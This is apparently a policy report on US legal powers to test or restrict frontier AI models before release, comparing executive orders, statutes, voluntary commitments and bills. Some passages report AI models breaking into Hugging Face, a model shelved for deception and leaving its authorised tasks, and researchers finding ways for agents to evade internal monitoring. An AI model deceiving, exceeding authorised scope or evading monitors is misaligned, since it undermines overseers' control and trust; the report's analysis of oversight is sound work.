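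The same report describes a bill that would restrict Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. Under the bill, a president could still declare an emergency over AI, but would have to do so openly.

Most of the Act is also temporary, so a reporting rule based on it could lose its legal basis whenever Congress missed a deadline to renew it. The Act's temporary parts lapsed for part of October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap funding law, moved the next expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration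 was still using the Act to fund energy projects in October.

Four provisions of the Defense Production Act do not expire, including section 708 but not the information power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI suggests that developers could use such agreements to share information about dangerous capabilities or adopt common safety standards. This could strengthen a voluntary process, but it wouldn't help officials compel a developer that refused to join.

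### Emergency powers, exports and contracts

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving foreign countries or nationals after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden used this law in Executive Order 14110 for a separate rule, which the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one of them might be training a powerful model. The proposal was less controversial than the reports required from American developers, and a president could probably demand similar information about foreign users of a model.

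LawAI suggests going further by requiring American developers to pass safety evaluations before they sell subscriptions abroad, although a developer could avoid this requirement by selling only in the United States. IEEPA also exempts information and "informational materials", and it is unclear whether a model's weights qualify. Supporters of a broad reading of the president's powers under IEEPA can point to American sanctions on Russia, which already cover some cloud services, as Harvard Law Review notes.

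In February 2026, the Supreme Court made ambitious uses of IEEPA riskier. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held six to three that the Act's power to regulate imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before accepting that a statute grants a power of vast economic or political importance. The other three in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

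A licensing system for AI would also base a large power on general words in an old statute. A ban on foreign use would be easier to defend than a tariff, because IEEPA expressly mentions prohibiting transactions. But a release to American users involves no foreign party, so IEEPA is a poor basis for stopping such a release. Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject using IEEPA to impose a compulsory review on American companies.

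Export controls have already taken a frontier model offline, though the legality of the June 2026 letter is disputed. Commerce can act quickly under these rules. In August 2022 it used an is-informed letter to immediately require licences for certain Nvidia chip exports to China and Russia. The rules don't give officials a general right to test an unreleased model, but Commerce could make testing a condition of a licence. It could also lift a restriction in return for promises of access, as it did with Anthropic.

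Export controls do not apply to a purely domestic release. They also generally exclude software that a developer has published without restrictions, so they are a weak way to control open-weight models.

The government can also set terms as a customer. The Procurement Act lets the president issue directives to make federal purchasing economical and efficient, and courts have generally required only a "reasonably close nexus" between a directive and that purpose. LawAI thinks an order requiring AI safety terms in federal AI contracts would probably survive a court challenge. A contract could give officials access to each new model for 30 days, or bar the contractor from releasing a model before a review.

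Courts have not always been so lenient. Several federal appeals courts blocked Biden's 2021 requirement that contractors' staff be vaccinated against COVID-19, mainly because they doubted that the Procurement Act allowed such a broad public health measure. The government would have a better case for testing a model it planned to buy than for testing everything else the company made. A developer can turn down the contract, but that could be expensive. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the government is a significant customer for many of these systems.

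Two other laws are less promising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand confidential business information for industry studies, so it could collect reports about safety testing. It can also sue over unfair or deceptive practices, but it has little experience with threats to national security. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act lets the president close or take over certain electronic devices in a national emergency. A lawyer might stretch this to cover data centres, but LawAI considers that unlikely and unprecedented.

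The table summarises how far each power could go without a new statute.

| Power | Require reports | Require early access | Block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Plausible; Biden did it, but no court ruled | Doubtful | No |
| Title I of the Defense Production Act | Not its main purpose | Stronger for products already on sale | Possible in theory, but unprecedented |
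| IEEPA | Yes, for foreign transactions | Perhaps as a condition of foreign sales | Foreign use only, with exceptions for information |
| Export controls | Yes, for records about exports | Only as a licence condition or part of a settlement | Foreign use only; disputed for closed models |
| Contract terms | Yes, from companies that accept them | Yes, from companies that accept them | By agreement only |
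| FTC powers | Yes, for industry studies | Doubtful | Case by case, if a release is unfair or deceptive |

### Is releasing a model speech?

Even an order authorized by statute has to respect constitutional rights. A developer prevented from releasing a model could invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts would then have to decide whether a model or its output counts as speech.

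The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal court agreed that the program's source code was speech. An appeals panel upheld the result in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before a final decision. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Programmers can explain ideas to one another in source code, whereas weights are a huge list of numbers that tells a computer what to do.

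They think the First Amendment probably does protect text that people write with a model's help. A developer could also argue that its training decisions determine what the model produces, much as an editor decides what to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that using an algorithm to choose and arrange other people's posts can be protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The Court has not decided whether the developer's argument applies to AI models.

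If a release is speech, a rule that forbids it until officials approve is a prior restraint, which courts treat with great suspicion. The government could cite *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court accepted that a system for licensing films could be lawful with strict safeguards. Censors had to decide quickly, justify any ban and promptly bring the dispute before a judge. Mark and Scher expect that a system for approving AI models could be lawful on similar grounds. A wait that ended automatically after 30 days would be much easier to defend than one that lasted until the testers were satisfied.

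Classifying AI research would be harder to defend than reviewing products. Mark and Scher think the government would have to show that publishing the research threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

Giving testers private access would not restrain speech if the developer could still release the model on schedule. Requiring reports raises a different concern, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found part of a California law probably unconstitutional because it made social media companies report their policies on contested subjects such as hate speech. A requirement to report how often a model completed a hacking test would be easier to defend because that information is more factual.

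### Pressure without a formal order

Officials can violate the First Amendment without banning anything. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers visited distributors to see what they had done in response. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court found that it had created a system of informal censorship.

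The Court applied this principle again in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA claimed that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its political views. The justices unanimously allowed the case to proceed. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade companies, but they may not threaten companies with government power to suppress speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts look at the wording and tone of the request, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

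These tests give mixed results for the government's request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's public description of the request mentioned no threat, and the two White House offices that made it had no direct power to stop a release. But Commerce had recently used such a power against Anthropic, giving it 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI must have noticed. It points to the same pattern in military contracting, where OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon the day after the government punished Anthropic for trying to negotiate its own contract.

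The government's best reply is that a company can be cautious without being coerced. OpenAI used the preview to improve its safeguards, and it had its own reasons to avoid a cyber attack traced to its model. The ban on threats is well established, but to apply it a court would need evidence of what officials said and why the company agreed. The precedents concern speech, so they would help a developer less if courts decided that releasing a model was conduct rather than speech.

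Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth could have got what he wanted from Anthropic without winning in court, as long as his threat was credible. An uncertain law can therefore give officials influence that a clear limit on their power would not.

### Inspections, trade secrets and procedure

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Officials would normally need a warrant to enter a developer's offices without consent and run tests on its model. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to contest a demand before being punished for refusing. A few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, are an exception, but AI development doesn't have their history of close regulation.

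Officials could avoid most of this difficulty by sending a subpoena that the developer could challenge before complying. Courts usually enforce a subpoena if the agency has authority to investigate and its demand is relevant and not excessive. That rule is settled for documents, but it is less clear that it covers live access to a model, because testers would be using the model to produce new information instead of collecting existing records.

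Compulsory access could also lead to a claim for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret data to register its pesticides. The Court found that disclosing the data could be a taking if the company had submitted it while the law guaranteed confidentiality. It found no taking for data submitted after Congress changed the terms, because Monsanto knew the new terms and still chose to register its products.

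The government could rely on this second part of the ruling by publishing its terms in advance and making early access a condition of release. A developer could answer with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court said that selling raisins was not a special government benefit that officials could grant in exchange for a company's property. The same argument could apply to selling access to software. It is also uncertain whether testing alone takes any property, because a model remains secret if the testers keep it secret. The developer's claim would be stronger if officials leaked the weights, gave them to a competitor or kept using the model for intelligence work. A successful claim would usually lead to compensation rather than an order to stop the tests.

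A simpler objection to a compulsory version of the August framework is that the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and explain its decision before the rule takes effect. The government could call the framework a policy statement, which needs no comment period, but courts look at whether a document is binding in practice. The government could also invoke exceptions for emergencies and for military or foreign affairs. These might cover some urgent measures but would be harder to justify for a permanent system that applies to civilian products.

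The general requirement is well settled, but whether an exception applies depends on the facts. An agency also can't normally enforce an unpublished rule against a company that never received actual notice of it. The developers at the August briefing might have had notice, but those left out would not. Mark and Scher expect rule-making to be one of the biggest obstacles to approving AI models, because models improve much faster than agencies can write rules. Congress could give an agency a quicker procedure, but a president can't change the Act by executive order.

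### What a request avoids

A truly voluntary request avoids nearly all of these problems. The president needs no special statute to ask a company for something. A developer that agrees to let officials test its model has consented to the inspection, and a contract can protect its secrets. The developer can still publish when it likes, so there is no prior restraint. Because the request binds nobody, officials can change the process without a public comment period.

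Ball and Frazier made this point on 5 May 2026, four weeks before Trump signed the order, as part of their case for a voluntary process. They proposed that developers give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before general release. If CAISI found a serious danger, it would tell CISA, whose director could consider whether a significant cyber incident was likely to occur soon. If the director found that it was, money could be released from a federal response fund to help hospitals, local governments and other organisations look for weaknesses. Officials could therefore act on a test result without controlling the model's release.

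Developers would have a reason to agree, because they would not want to be blamed for an attack after skipping a test. Ball and Frazier also argued that cooperation was the best way to avoid compulsory rules. Their proposal therefore depends partly on the pressure that Ball criticised in June, when he wrote that the process had become licensing in practice.

The protection lasts only as long as developers can realistically refuse. Executive Order 14409 contains no penalty for developers that refuse to take part, but it doesn't rule one out. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) warns that agencies could create incentives to take part, or that voluntary standards could later become conditions for government contracts. The government might lawfully prefer suppliers that had shared their models, but threatening an export control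 because a developer had refused to share a model would be much harder to defend, particularly if the model posed no separate danger.

A developer would be best placed to sue over such a threat. It could show lost sales, produce its messages with officials, and ask a judge to forbid the government from carrying it out. It might still prefer to negotiate, since the same government buys its products and controls its exports. Anthropic's successful challenge to the "supply chain risk" designation shows that a developer can win, although in that case the government had taken formal action.

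Customers and excluded partners would have more trouble suing. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed claims that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts. The companies had their own reasons for moderating content, and the people suing hadn't shown that government pressure caused their injuries or was likely to do so again. A hospital denied early access to a model would have to show that officials caused its exclusion and that a court order would probably get it access. It might fail to show this if the developer said it had made the choice itself.

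## How voluntary commitments by developers compare

Developers had been promising to test their models, and sometimes to share them, for almost three years before Trump signed Executive Order 14409. A voluntary commitment is a public promise or signed agreement that the law does not require. Most of these commitments concern testing by the company itself or by experts it chooses. Only a few companies have signed agreements to give the US government access to their models before release.

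### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They agreed to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to draw on independent experts for every major release. They would look for dangers including bias, hacking, self-replication, and help with biological and chemical weapons. They also promised to protect unreleased weights and to publish a safety report on each significant new model.

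The official text of the voluntary commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains no promise to give the government a model. The closest commitment is to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", which a company could keep by joining a forum on good practice. The companies also did not specify who would audit their systems or hold them to account, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023).

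At first the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, which included GPT-4. A company behind the frontier could therefore release a model far better than its last one without the commitments applying. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered models more powerful than each company's own best model. Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not cancel them.

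### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), recorded agreement among governments and companies that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Governments recognised their "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders evaluate models. In the statement, no company explicitly promises to hand over a model.

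British ministers described the outcome more strongly in a statement published by the UK Parliament, which welcomed companies' commitments to work with the new AI Safety Institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models". However, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to this had not yet given the institute access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The Bletchley statement set no deadline and did not define access, so critics had little to hold the companies to.

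At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), made more detailed promises. The UK government announced that each would publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025. The frameworks would set thresholds above which a model's risks, unless reduced, would be intolerable. If a company couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

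The companies promised much less about government access in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. They agreed to assess risks before deployment, and their assessments "should" consider evaluations by outsiders, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments take part, so a company could keep that promise by explaining that no government does. The text defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Anthropic or OpenAI is the US government, not the UK government.

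### Signed agreements with government testers

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first formal agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. Each signed a memorandum of understanding that set up access to its major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The announcement did not give a minimum period of access or describe what testers would receive. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. Still, the government had written agreements for access to unreleased models 21 months before Trump's order.

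Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in 2025 to reflect the administration's move away from AI safety, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. CAISI then renegotiated the two agreements to match the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the newer agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists, gives regular feedback. NIST did not announce any requirement to publish results or delay a release until testing ends.

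Lutnick had also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. Four weeks after the May announcement, Trump gave the NSA director the job of deciding which models the new process would cover.

### Companies' own frameworks

Some companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, before the Seoul summit called for them. METR (2025) compared the frameworks and found that they typically include capability thresholds, plans for protecting model weights, safeguards for release, and conditions for halting deployment. For example, a framework might prohibit the sale of a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon until the company has filters that experts fail to defeat.

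The company usually writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed them. Outsiders can criticise the result, but they can't normally overrule it. Even the company's own safety staff may not have final authority. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives.

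A company's threshold can also differ from the government's. Fortune reported that GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking because it found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not complete one. Officials still asked for a limited launch. Crossing a company's own threshold does not necessarily stop a release either. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections.

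### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) produced the most detailed study of the White House commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using documents the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

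The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through their agreements of August 2024. Google and Microsoft would probably have met it after signing with CAISI in May 2026. Because this was just one of the 30 indicators, a company could have scored 97% overall without giving a government anything that wasn't already public.

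A company could keep its word and still score low, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit where they found no public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish only some of what they did. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, but a company may have good security and prefer not to describe it. Other scores were too generous. Companies did very well on labelling AI-made images and sound partly because half of them made no models that produced either. The study is better evidence about how much the public can check than about how safely the companies behave. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal, define what counts as proof and require companies to report on their progress.

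The Seoul commitments were easier to check in one respect, because anyone could see whether a company had published a framework by the deadline. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met their commitments. By December 2025 four more companies had signed, and 12 of the 20 signatories had a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, among them Mistral and Zhipu, while IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count as frameworks for severe risks.

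Counting documents doesn't show whether a company followed them. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company said it was keeping. Both positions are arguable because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for publishing test results. But the critics had a good practical point, since a report published three weeks after launch can't help outsiders judge whether the launch is safe.

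### Where companies stood in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, the day after Trump signed the order, and a panel of seven experts graded them. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

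These grades partly reflect the institute's own views. For example, one of its 37 indicators was whether a company had endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence. The factual comparison behind the grades is more useful here, particularly the part about who tested each company's leading model before release.

| Company and model | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | CAISI, UK AISI and private testers |
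| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Private testers |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Private testers |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not specified |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | No public mention |

This list may understate government testing, because a company can give officials access without announcing it. Google and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI only a month before the evidence cutoff, so later models may have had more of it.

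OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the longest they had given an outside tester continuous access was between two and three weeks, less than the up to 30 days the order allows the government. Google gave testers models with the safety filters turned off. OpenAI went further and offered a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Outside testing is often not fully independent of the developer. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before a model's release, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its own safety reports. Some findings by government testers stay private because the testers prefer it. The institute also found no public evidence that any of the nine companies had hired independent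 experts to check its own tests for dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after the company had deployed it widely to its own staff. The institute recommended assessing the risks of internal use beforehand. By September, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Models like GPT-6 Astra have to pass it before staff can use them.

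### Promises withdrawn

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous for the available safeguards. It did so in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned similar pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

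The argument for such a change is that one company's pause may not make anyone safer. If a less careful competitor releases a similar model two months later, the public faces the same danger and the careful company has lost its influence. But developers have always had competitors, and a promise to pause is worth little if it lapses whenever pausing would put the company at a disadvantage.

The commitments that companies made at Seoul include no exception for competition. The companies can change their approach if they publicly explain why, but they promised without qualification not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it could raise them to get around this promise.

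By the summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify.

### Launches and training delayed

Developers sometimes did more than they had promised. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

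Shelving a nearly finished product costs a company sales, so it is better evidence of commitment than a published pledge. But outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would still have shelved the model if a competitor had been about to overtake the company.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

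Twelve days earlier, the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February change. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's revised policy no longer required it to slow down without waiting for its competitors, but it had now done so.

The delay may achieve little by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, and other companies have not stopped. The pause on releases could matter more to the public, because it depends on better filters and has no fixed end date.

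### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements that let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

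In an earlier METR project with this kind of access, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Government testers who received only a finished model 30 days before launch could not have found this gap.

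METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and their main power is to publish. Bank examiners have more authority, because a bank can't tell them to leave and a regulator can act on what they find.

### What the order adds and leaves out

The table compares the terms of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, with those of the main kinds of voluntary commitment. "Not announced" means the public notices of the CAISI agreements do not include the term.

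| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | CAISI agreements | Company frameworks | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which models count | The company, by comparison with earlier models | The company | Not announced | The company | The NSA director sets the threshold |
| Who tests | The company and outside experts | The company, with outsiders "as appropriate" | CAISI and other agencies | The company and testers it chooses | The government |
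| When | For each major release | Before deployment, and sometimes during training | Before and after release | Set by the company | Up to 30 days before other partners get the model |
| What the public sees | A report on each significant model | A framework and an account of how the company follows it | No promise announced | The framework, often with test results | No publication required |
| If a company refuses | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty announced | Public criticism | No penalty in the order |
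| How it ends | When regulation covers the same issues | No end date | Not announced | The company can rewrite it | A president can revoke it |

The order mainly adds coordination. Under their own frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic can set different thresholds for the same danger, and each has a commercial interest in where its threshold is set. The NSA director can apply one threshold to both. The order also brings several agencies into one process and lets developers work with them on choosing who should get a model early. CAISI could test a model under its agreements with developers, but the announcements of those agreements did not include a role for it in choosing a company's first customers.

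The NSA also contributes its classified knowledge of real attacks. But CAISI's agreements already allowed staff from other agencies to take part in classified testing, so the government could have used some of this expertise without an order.

A common timetable is the weakest of the three additions. The order sets no minimum, so one developer could give officials three days and another 30, and both would comply.

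The public may learn less from a review under the order than from a company's own commitments. Companies that follow the White House and Seoul texts have to publish something, even if late. Officials have no such duty under the order, and they have refused to release even the procedures. OpenAI's own report shows how easily UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards, but not how the model scored on the NSA's benchmark.

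Private testers may depend on a developer for money or future work. Government testers don't, but the government also buys AI models and has fought one of the leading developers in court. METR can publish a finding that embarrasses Anthropic or OpenAI, subject to redactions, but an NSA employee who found that officials had cleared a dangerous model for political reasons could not simply publish that.

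The order also covers fewer dangers than the companies' 2023 commitments. Its benchmark measures only hacking, while the companies also agreed to check whether their models could help with biological weapons, replicate themselves or show bias. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, including its reported deception. A hacking benchmark might not have revealed this behavior, whatever the model scored.

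Developers can follow both the order and their earlier commitments, but a company with limited time before a launch might concentrate on the review that officials care about most. It could then treat the government's lack of objection as a reason to do less testing of its own, even though the government examined only one kind of risk.

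## What statutes and bills require instead

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires AI developers to let the government test a model before release. State laws require reports, and several bills in Congress would go further. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Reporting laws in the states

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of release. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same requirements. Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, does too, and adds independent audits.

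The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the three laws differ more on deadlines and fines. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states can fine them up to $3 million for later violations.

All three laws impose a duty to report, the second step of the ladder. State officials don't receive the model, and a company can publish its report and release the model to customers at the same time. The reports help outsiders check a company's promises but don't give defenders time to prepare before the release.

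### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large developers to have a licensed private auditor examine them every six months. The Future of Privacy Forum found that federal testing would stay voluntary. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft.

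That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), is also mainly a reporting law. A developer would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk by the time it releases a model. It would have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the draft. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

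The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier would judge whether the company's own framework was good enough, while a yearly audit would check whether the company followed it. The verifier would have access to the company's systems, staff and unredacted records, and would report to the company and to Commerce at the same time. The government itself would not test models before release.

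One clause of the bill would bar a large developer from developing or deploying a frontier model until it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts and paid a fee. This requirement is closer to registering a company than to licensing a model, because the bill gives the official who receives the statement no grounds for refusing it.

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's release, development or internal use if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, this means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

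The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which could last at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If there was no time for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide and would bear the burden of proof. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, though the Secretary could renew it. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger.

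These rules would have addressed much of Anthropic's complaint about the lack of detail in Commerce's letter of June 2026. They would have helped less in court, because judges could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the developer made a constitutional claim. The episode lasted 18 days, so Commerce could have imposed the same suspension under the bill and withdrawn it before any judge examined the evidence.

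The bill would also make section 8 the only way for anyone in the executive branch, "including the President", to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model, so a developer might use it against an informal request like the one that limited GPT-5.6. Officials could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason for a restriction. Commerce's June letter relied on other grounds.

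In exchange for federal rules, states would lose most of their power to impose their own reporting and audit duties on developers. The bill doesn't delay this change, but it gives developers a year to publish their federal frameworks, so state duties could end before some of the federal ones began.

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, wanted a committee session in September to amend the bill, and he wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, no AI bill that had cleared a House committee over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In early December, there was still no report of a House vote on the FRONTIER Act.

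### Compulsory federal testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025, and it has not become law. It would impose a duty to give access, the third step of the ladder. Anyone building a model above the bill's compute threshold would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

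Even if the department concluded that a model was dangerous, the bill would not let it forbid the release. But the bill doesn't make clear how long a developer must take part, so a cautious company would probably wait until officials said they had finished. The duty to take part could then work like a licence with no deadline. The minimum fine might not worry the largest companies, since a product that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $27 million a day.

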